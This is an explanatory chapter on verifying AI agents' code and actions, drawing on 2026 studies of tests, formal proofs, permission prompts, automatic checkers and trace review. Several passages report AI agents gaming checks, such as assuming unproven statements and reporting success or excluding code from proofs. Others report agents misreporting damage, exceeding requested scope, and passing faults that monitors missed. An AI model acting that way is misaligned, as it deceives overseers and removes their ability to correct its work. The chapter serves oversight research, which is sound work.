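Code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Most had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real programming tasks.

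Maintainers don't always agree on what counts as good code. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the test-passing AI changes were still not good enough to merge, and the agents' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some of these changes were only untidy, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

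The newest model in that comparison dates from September 2025, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually do. Today's agents would probably do better. But a later test found a gap even without counting style. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt all 500 tasks, and it passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. An AI auditor then tried to write new tests that the project's own fix would pass and Claude's would fail. It overturned 134 of the 425 passing changes, nearly a third, which lowered the share of all tasks passed to 58.2%.

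That share may be somewhat too high, because a fix can differ from the project's own in ways that nobody would mind. Ordinary tests can also reject valid solutions, because programmers often write them to check one particular change, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Many developers are already more cautious about AI-written changes than human-written ones, even when the changes pass their tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers whether they would accept a change without requesting more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For documentation updates, 85.4% were willing if a person had written the change and 66.9% if an AI had. The gap was similar for added tests.

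The loan-loss script could also pass every test and still be unacceptable. If the agent has typed the default rates into dozens of lines, the totals will be right today, but staff will probably miss a line when they next update the rates.

### Why no tool can check every program

Testing always leaves some inputs untried, and the bank cannot replace it with a tool that reads any program and reports with certainty whether it will misbehave. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no such tool can exist. *Rice's theorem* concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program does when it runs, not how its text looks. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer correctly for every program.

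The argument turns a perfect checker into something that mathematicians already knew to be impossible:

1. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will ever report a negative loss.
2. Take any other program, A, and write a new program that runs A, throws away A's output and then reports a loss of −1.
3. If A eventually finishes, the new program reports a negative loss. If A runs forever, the new program never gets that far.
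4. The tool's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether A finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the tool can't exist.

The same construction, slightly adapted, works for any other behaviour.

The bank's script may still be analysable, because the theorem rules out only a single method that works on *all* programs. People and tools can fully analyse many particular programs, and a script that goes once through a finite list of loans is a good candidate. A tool can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes returning "don't know", or by accepting only programs in a restricted language. The theorem applies to AI reviewers too, since they are programs, but it is no excuse for missing an ordinary bug that a careful reader could find.

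### Proof-carrying code

Another way round the theorem is to make the program's author supply a proof. A formal proof starts from a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. It then shows that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, in steps that a machine can check. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is routine, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

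A proof also suits a body that reviews documents, because it is a static artifact that settles a question about behaviour, including behaviour on inputs that don't exist yet.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used such proofs to let an operating system run programs from untrusted sources. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, sets out the general method:

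1. The people who will run the code publish a safety policy, which might state what parts of memory a program may read.
2. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The recipient's computer works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish. A small, simple checker then confirms that the proof establishes it.
4. The recipient runs the program as often as necessary without repeating the check.

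The producer does the hard work of building the proof, and the recipient has to trust only the policy and the checking software. If someone tampers with the program in transit, the proof will normally no longer fit and the checker will reject the program. In the rare case where the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy.

The guarantee covers only what the policy requires. Necula's main example is a program that adds up a list of numbers. Its policy restricts access to memory and requires the result to be a whole number, but does not require the sum to be correct, so a program that always returned zero could have passed the same check. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a related scheme in which an AI agent supplies a certificate for an individual action.

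### AI-written verified software in 2026

For decades, writing proofs took so much work that developers mostly reserved them for critical software. AI has sharply reduced that work. In Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software, including encryption and secure messaging. Software tools proved all 49,280 of the small statements its guarantees depend on. One component took about six hours of human supervision, while a comparable one had taken a junior developer about six weeks. From that single comparison, Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than proving such software by hand.

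Most of those proofs show only that the software won't fail in certain ways, such as reading outside its memory. Agents also proved that a few components, including standard encryption routines, compute the right results.

Whole projects are harder to write and prove than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects with specifications that people had reviewed, and 90 minutes to write and prove each one. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, satisfied 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. OpenAI has since released much stronger models. In five cases, agents replaced an efficient method with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove. The specifications allowed this.

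Most AI-written software has still not been formally verified. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's agents built in two weeks.

Agents have also tried to get round the checks. One of Philipp's agents could not prove some statements, so it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After a new rule forbade this, agents excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. Philipp's later system, described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), has stricter controls. People review the specifications, and the system then blocks the agents that write the code from changing them. A separate agent reruns every check from a clean start, and a public list records every assumption the proofs still rely on.

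The tools themselves can be wrong. That project found errors in three proof checkers and five of the solvers that search for answers. One defence is to run two checkers written by different people or agents. Lean (2026), the project behind a language for writing both programs and proofs, already lists several independent versions of its core checker.

### Reading the specification

If a machine checks the proof, the reviewer's remaining task is to decide whether the specification requires the right thing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification, so the proof that it is "correct" is valid even though it returns 0 instead of 7 when given 5, 3 and 7.

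Many specifications require even less. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system for writing verified code. The proof tool accepted 99.1% of the model's answers to one set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal requirement for the result. The worked example in the prompt had none either, so the model was following its instructions. In a stricter system that always tied the proof to a separate specification, 11% to 15% of fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely cause, though errors in translation or in the tests could explain some of the failures.

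A wrong or missing requirement can be hard to notice in real software. In the collection that Philipp describes, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order of the fields. The opening exchange with another computer also worked, and the mistake showed only when OpenSSH, an independent program, could not read the first encrypted message. Proven software therefore still needs tests, especially against code that the same agent did not write.

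Ten AI agents built a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Their proof, checked in Lean, shows that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fits within a size limit. This is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't cover damaged files or files that other programs made. *Who Watches the Watchers* (kirancodes) describes an attempt to break the software with fuzzing, which found two bugs. According to jmason (2026), one was in a part that nobody had specified, and the other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assume is correct.

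AI can help to write specifications, but the bank should not leave the job to it. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification, it solved about 95% of the programming tasks, compared with 85% without one. Asking it to write its own specification did not improve on the 85%. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and most of the rest failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

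If an existing program is trustworthy, it can serve as the specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) has agents write faster versions of programs and prove that they behave identically to the originals. The bank could use this method to speed up an approved script, but the new version would keep every mistake in the old one, including any skipped borrowers.

For a new specification, a reviewer can ask some practical questions:

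- What is the laziest program that would satisfy it?
- Which inputs does it exclude?
- What does the proof assume about other software?
- Does a version with a known bug fail the check, as it should?

For the loan-loss script, an agent might prove that the total equals the sum of the expected losses of every borrower it graded. The proof could be valid even though the script skips borrowers with missing notes, because it covers only graded borrowers. A better specification would require every loan in the bank's ledger to appear exactly once in the results, and a borrower with missing notes to keep last month's grade. It would also require the script to stop if the language model returns anything other than a valid grade.

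The bank could prove all of this for any reply the model might give, so the provider could not break these guarantees by updating the model. The bank could not prove that a borrower deserves grade 3, because nobody can write an exact specification of a deserved grade. It still needs its credit officers' judgement and the record of who later defaults to assess whether a grade is deserved.

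## Approving an agent's actions before they run

The bank can read, test and prove things about a finished script before relying on it. But the agent that prepares the forecast also acts while it works. It queries the loan database, runs programs and saves files, and a mistake in any of these steps can do harm before anyone sees a forecast. Many agents therefore stop and ask a person for permission.

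### How an approval prompt works

The agent's language model proposes an action, such as a command to run. The program around the model checks the proposal against the program's settings, then runs it, refuses it or shows it to a person. If the person allows the command, it usually runs with that person's access to files and systems. The model receives the result and proposes its next action. A session can include hundreds of these rounds.

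Someone who approves an agent's action has to predict its effect, usually in the middle of other work, whereas a code reviewer looks at a change that already exists and can come back to it later. The effect may also not show in the finished product. If an agent reads a file of passwords while producing a correct forecast, the forecast looks the same as it would have if the agent had never opened the file.

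The text of a command can be a poor guide to its effect. If an agent asks to run `python3 monthly_forecast.py`, a 600-line script, the analyst who clicks "allow" approves every line, including any the agent has rewritten since the analyst last read it. Someone could even change the script between the click and the run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives several real examples of commands that were hard to judge from their text. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but on Unix computers that character also stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory. OpenAI's agent Codex showed a user a dense script of checks and searches whose only effect was to replace one word in one file.

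Software filters that look for dangerous commands have the same weakness. A filter may block the usual command for deleting files but miss a short Python program that deletes them.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. In 158 of them somebody had confirmed actual harm. The rest described weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. The researchers then assigned causes, and a report could have several:

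| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The software around the model, such as a filter that missed a command | 218 |
| The model, such as deleting files when asked to archive them | 168 |
| The user's review | 105 |

Of the 105 reports in the last group, 80 involved automatic approval, typically because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems.

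The reports can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm, because people seldom write about sessions that go well. They do show how much harm a wrong approval can do. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and attacks led to losses that nobody could fully recover. Agents were also unreliable at reporting the damage. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

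### Careful code reviewers are not always careful approvers

A bank may not be able to rely on developers who read code closely to read approval prompts closely too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, asking how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

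Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long developers had used agents. The survey can't establish the cause, and a quick approval may be sensible for a familiar, harmless action.

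Developers who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without checking carefully. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Still, 77% checked riskier requests more closely, namely those to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Some problems came from actions that no permission prompt had covered. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too.

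Both surveys rely on self-reports. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports, from records of what users did, that they approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove users were careless, because if only one request in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

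The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so a bank employee guarding real loan records might do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the gap is large, and the decline over a session fits what practitioners say about themselves.

### Attention as a limited budget

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two systems for deciding when to ask a person. One asks five times a day and the other 500 times. The second is not necessarily safer, even though a person sees more actions, because each routine prompt uses up attention that the person may need later for a dangerous action.

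Turan's model puts a number on this. A reviewer is fully reliable for the first *C* prompts. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (prompts so far − *C*)), once the number of prompts exceeds *C*

Suppose *C* is 25, and one of the agent's 500 actions in a day is dangerous. If the reviewer is prompted to approve all 500, their reliability falls to 20% by the 65th prompt and stays there. They then have about a 27% chance of catching the dangerous action, assuming it is equally likely to come at any point. If the reviewer is prompted for only five actions, they are certain to catch the dangerous one if it is among the five.

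The system that prompts less often is safer only if its prompts include the dangerous action more than 27% of the time. Five prompts chosen at random would include it only 1% of the time.

Turan used a model rather than an experiment on people and assumed the shape of the decline, so the conclusion that too many prompts can reduce safety follows partly from that assumption. The model also doesn't support asking very rarely. In a simulation with 125 deliberately difficult actions and the same capacity of 25, the best policy requested approval for 64% of them and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action required approval.

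The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous command, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of them even early in a session. If the bank's staff resembled those testers, cutting the number of prompts would help but would leave most dangerous commands undetected. The bank would also have to make the prompts easier to judge or depend on them less.

### Rules that users write in advance

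A user could settle some decisions once, with a rule such as "never delete anything". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through 18 simulated actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. In the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the person. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

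The rules weakened protection. People asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, while people with rules blocked about 40%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they did not reliably reduce the total time people spent once Yan included the time for writing them.

The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. The study can't show why these participants were more lenient.

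Participants were reluctant to choose "never" partly because the categories were broad. A ban on spending would also have stopped the airport ride that the user wanted. But 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for private information even though no task required it. They did not know in advance which requests would come. A bank that runs the same forecast every month knows which requests to expect, so it can write firmer and narrower rules than Yan's participants could.

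Rules that allow actions can also be too broad. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

### Prompts that state the consequences

A request can look harmless on its own and still break an instruction because of an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent earlier copied raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and now asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, and nothing in the request mentions the raw rows.

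The researchers designed a prompt that shows the user's original instruction, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the file was built from raw invoice rows, linked to the recorded steps behind it. The person then decides whether the action breaks the instruction. The researchers compared this prompt with three others in a study of 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

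| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

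Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% may be due to chance, because the plausible range for the adjusted difference of 7.9 points runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The consequence prompt was no better than the log when a violation depended on several linked steps.

Real work would be a harder test, because people stay alert when half of all requests are bad, and far fewer are bad in practice. The prompt also depends on software that traces where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues' version detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, and a confident summary that left out a violation could easily mislead a reviewer.

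Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 500 would take more than four and a half hours, while five would take less than three minutes. Such prompts therefore suit a system that already lets routine actions run without approval.

### Automatic approval of low-risk actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets an agent read and search files without approval. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without approval, because people can review the edits later and restore earlier versions. A separate AI model checks most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

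In tests on Anthropic employees' work, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The same kind of mistake may help explain a much worse result in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), where the checkers of three widely used agents wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the user's request, including deleting another user's work. A command that is dangerous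 in any context is easier to recognise than one that is wrong only because of who owns the files, so it helps if the user states exactly what the agent may touch.

Anthropic made automatic checking the default on several of its plans in August 2026. It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checking. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

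Some organisations decide which actions need approval by where the agent is acting. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents may edit files in the user's project freely but must ask before they write elsewhere or submit a computing job. An edit outside the project could change the agent's own permission settings.

### Running first and deciding afterwards

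If the bank can undo an action, nobody has to predict its effect. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer. The agent can work with the changed files, but the user's own files stay the same until the user accepts the result. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can go back to an earlier state.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that tidies the layout of code, also destroyed files. Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the task. For example, one script copied a program to a new folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS still held those changes for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with about the same success rate. The 11 projects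 had at most 41 lines of code, so a damaged file would have been easier to spot than in a bank's systems.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a related method called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy, checks the observed effects against the task and reverses the command if it fails.

A file system can't undo a payment, a change to an outside database, or an email that someone has read. It also can't undo an agent's reading a password, so YoloFS asks for approval before an agent opens sensitive files. Somebody still has to review the held changes before accepting them, although a list of altered files is easier to judge than a command.

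### Permissions for the loan-loss agent

The bank can combine these methods, because it knows what the monthly forecast requires:

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read this month's balances and notes | Allow | Every forecast needs them |
| Draft the workbook in a separate folder | Allow, and keep earlier versions | The bank can restore any file |
| Change the script, the prompt or the default rates | Ask, and show the changed lines and the effect on the total | The change would affect every later forecast |
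| Send the total to the accounts | Ask, and show where the figures came from | Others will act on it |
| Change a balance in the loan database | Never | No step of the forecast requires it |

In an ordinary month, the analyst would get one prompt, for the total, and could spend half an hour on it. The administrator should enforce the ban on changing balances by giving the agent a read-only database account, rather than relying on a prompt or a filter. The database will then refuse the change however the agent words the command.

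## Judging an agent's work from its record

The bank's permissions let the loan-loss agent do most of its work without asking anyone, so somebody has to judge that work afterwards. Suppose that one month the agent had the language model grade every borrower three times, got slightly different grades each time, and kept the set that gave the lowest loss. Suppose it also copied the officers' notes into its drafts folder, where other staff can open them. The workbook contains one set of grades and its formulas are correct, so a reviewer who sees only the workbook has no reason to suspect that the agent did either of these things.

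The reviewer could learn about both from the *trace*, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions, tool results and stated reasoning. But a trace can run to hundreds of steps, so reviewers often get something shorter.

| What the reviewer gets | What it contains | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Final product | The workbook and the memo | The two discarded sets of grades and the copied notes |
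| Summary | The agent's description of its work | Anything the agent omits or gets wrong |
| Full trace | Every recorded step | Steps the software did not log; in practice, also steps the reviewer can't find |
| Structured account | Requirements, assumptions and evidence, with links to the trace | Assumptions that nobody listed |

### What people miss in a step-by-step display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The agent's ordinary display lists the plan and every action, with screenshots and a short summary of each group of steps. All participants worked at a large technology company.

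In the opening study, 12 people each ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In the wrong pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

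Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or checked the steps only if the answer seemed odd. A reader who does this has no reason to check the steps behind an estimated price that looks plausible.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a paragraph with links to screenshots. The third listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

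| Display | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Linked paragraph | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. An agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still carry out one of them badly.

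For the last study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the full trace. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half with this design and half with the ordinary display. With the new design, they caught errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, and felt more confident. But their accuracy rose only from 73% (35 of 48 verdicts) to 77% (37 of 48). In both of the additional correct verdicts, participants accepted a right answer. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

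Participants' confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This rise is the only difference whose 95% range excludes zero, and it barely does. With only 12 people, the gain in speed may be due to chance. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy.

The ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent's claim to have met it was wrong. A bank that adopts such a checklist should therefore base the ticks on tool results.

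### Finding decisions in long traces

Agents that do research can work for hours and produce a lot of output. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use such agents, and all of them had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000.

Atlas shows a run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected. In a controlled study, 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on their own research questions, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments.

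All 14 people preferred Atlas for understanding the agent's decisions, and the median workload rating fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. The chat log also contained the abandoned directions, but people often could not find them there. In the bank's case, the reviewer could miss the two discarded sets of grades even if they appeared somewhere in the middle of a complete trace.

These results are participants' own ratings, and Suh and colleagues did not measure whether Atlas helped anyone catch more errors. Given the Magentic-UI studies, higher confidence alone is not very reassuring. In a week-long trial with six of the participants, Atlas did help catch one error. The chat summary suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the data.

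### Turning a trace into a report

Software can also convert a trace into a structured account. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, split the user's goal into separate requirements and ask three questions about each one at every step:

- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- Do the agent's own statements or tool inputs support that?
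- Do the results that tools returned support it?

A language model proposes the answers, and it must cite a place in the trace for each "yes". Fixed rules then compare the three answers. If the agent moves on to the totals and nothing in the trace indicates that it graded every borrower, the report labels that requirement "ungrounded".

To measure faithfulness, the researchers had people write reference reports for 32 traces. The method's reports matched 82% of the reference entries on average, counting an entry only if it had no mistakes. When the same model filled in the same form in a single pass, it matched 6%. The model was small (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), so a stronger one would probably narrow the gap. People also judged all 32 explanations based on the method's reports to be faithful to the trace, but about half of those the model wrote directly from the trace.

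"Faithful" here means consistent with the trace. The method does not assess whether the agent's answer is right. One of its labels is also too lenient for a bank. If the agent writes "all borrowers graded" and no tool result confirms it, the report labels the requirement "self grounded" and counts this as agreement between behaviour and evidence. The bank's reviewer should treat that label as a warning.

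A simpler account lists each claim with its source. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) had an agent document the careers and influence of ten medical researchers. For each of the 507 findings, two staff members independently opened the source and accepted, edited or rejected the finding. Both considered 82% of the findings usable. Each reviewer took a median of 14 minutes per researcher, compared with the 15 hours staff had estimated for assembling a record by hand.

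That is about 20 seconds per finding, which is enough to confirm a grant but probably not to judge a borrower's grade. The reviewers also disagreed often. Of the 93 findings that at least one of them rejected, the other accepted 62. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether records made this way are better or worse than the ones staff would have written.

### AI judges of traces

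An AI model can read a long trace much faster than a person. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models read such traces. The researchers recorded people doing pairs of similar computer tasks, then swapped the instructions within each pair, so each swapped recording shows competent, finished work that does not match its instruction. In one, somebody designs a logo over 115 steps but draws a pentagon where the instruction asks for a triangle.

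The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, scored 80.9% on the harder of two test sets. The score averages a judge's accuracy on valid and invalid work, so guessing would give 50%. Tools did not help every model. Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, scored 77.6% when given the recording directly and 70.4% with tools. OpenAI and others have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

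Models with similar scores can make very different mistakes. GPT-5.5 rejected 90.0% of the invalid work but accepted only 71.8% of the valid work. Qwen without tools rejected 61.5% of the invalid work and accepted 93.8% of the valid work. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 runs were faulty, GPT-5.5 would accept about 10 faulty runs and reject about 254 sound ones, while Qwen would accept nearly 40 faulty runs and reject about 56 sound ones. A bank with staff to recheck the rejections would prefer GPT-5.5.

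The judges were worst at identifying unwanted side effects, where the work achieves its goal but also does something harmful or unrequested. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, approved a run that posted an unrequested project update to a channel for all staff. The copied officers' notes are the same kind of fault. The test covers only near misses by people, so it provides little evidence of how well judges spot agents that crash, loop or stray from the task.

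### The case for reading logs

Developers usually report how often an agent passes a test, without examining how it passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such scores can mislead. An agent may pass by finding the answer online, fail because a tool is broken, or do something dangerous on the way to a correct result.

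Their main example is τ-bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They read logs with the help of AI judges, then checked each task by hand, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as expected answers that contradicted the airline's own policy. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that 13 models completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The logs also showed that customers who kept pressing were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy as they were Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

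Kirgis and colleagues argue that writing better tests is not enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also reject the objection that only results matter, because a test has to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and success through a lucky shortcut is weak evidence of that.

A harder objection is that AI judges of logs also make mistakes, so someone has to check their work. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than completing a long task. The AgentHorizon scores don't contradict this, because those judges had to decide whether the work as a whole met its instruction. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend comparing the judge's labels with human labels on logs that weren't used to write the judge's instructions.

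The bank could follow this advice by giving a judge a narrow question, such as "How many times did the agent grade the borrowers, and which grades did it use?" The judge would need to see the agent's instructions as well as its actions, and a person should check a sample of the judge's answers.

### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. Training repeats three steps:

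1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the training data and train a fresh verifier, which has to cope with the latest tricks.

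The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correctness, people became slower and less accurate as training continued, and the solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. When training used the game, people got better at judging the helpful solutions, which by the end were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct.

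But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. The method worked with a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training computation, but not with one ten times smaller or one as large as the prover.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by using two models. One learns only to solve problems. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite each solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their tests with small models, 57.0% of the solver's answers were correct, as were 56.9% of the translated solutions, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

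Both methods need problems with known answers, and the bank won't know for a year which borrowers default. The methods also make an answer easier to check without showing how the model reached it. The translator, for example, writes its explanation after another model has chosen the answer. A clear derivation of the loss total would help the reviewer check the arithmetic, but it could leave out the two discarded sets of grades.

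### Stated reasoning as a record

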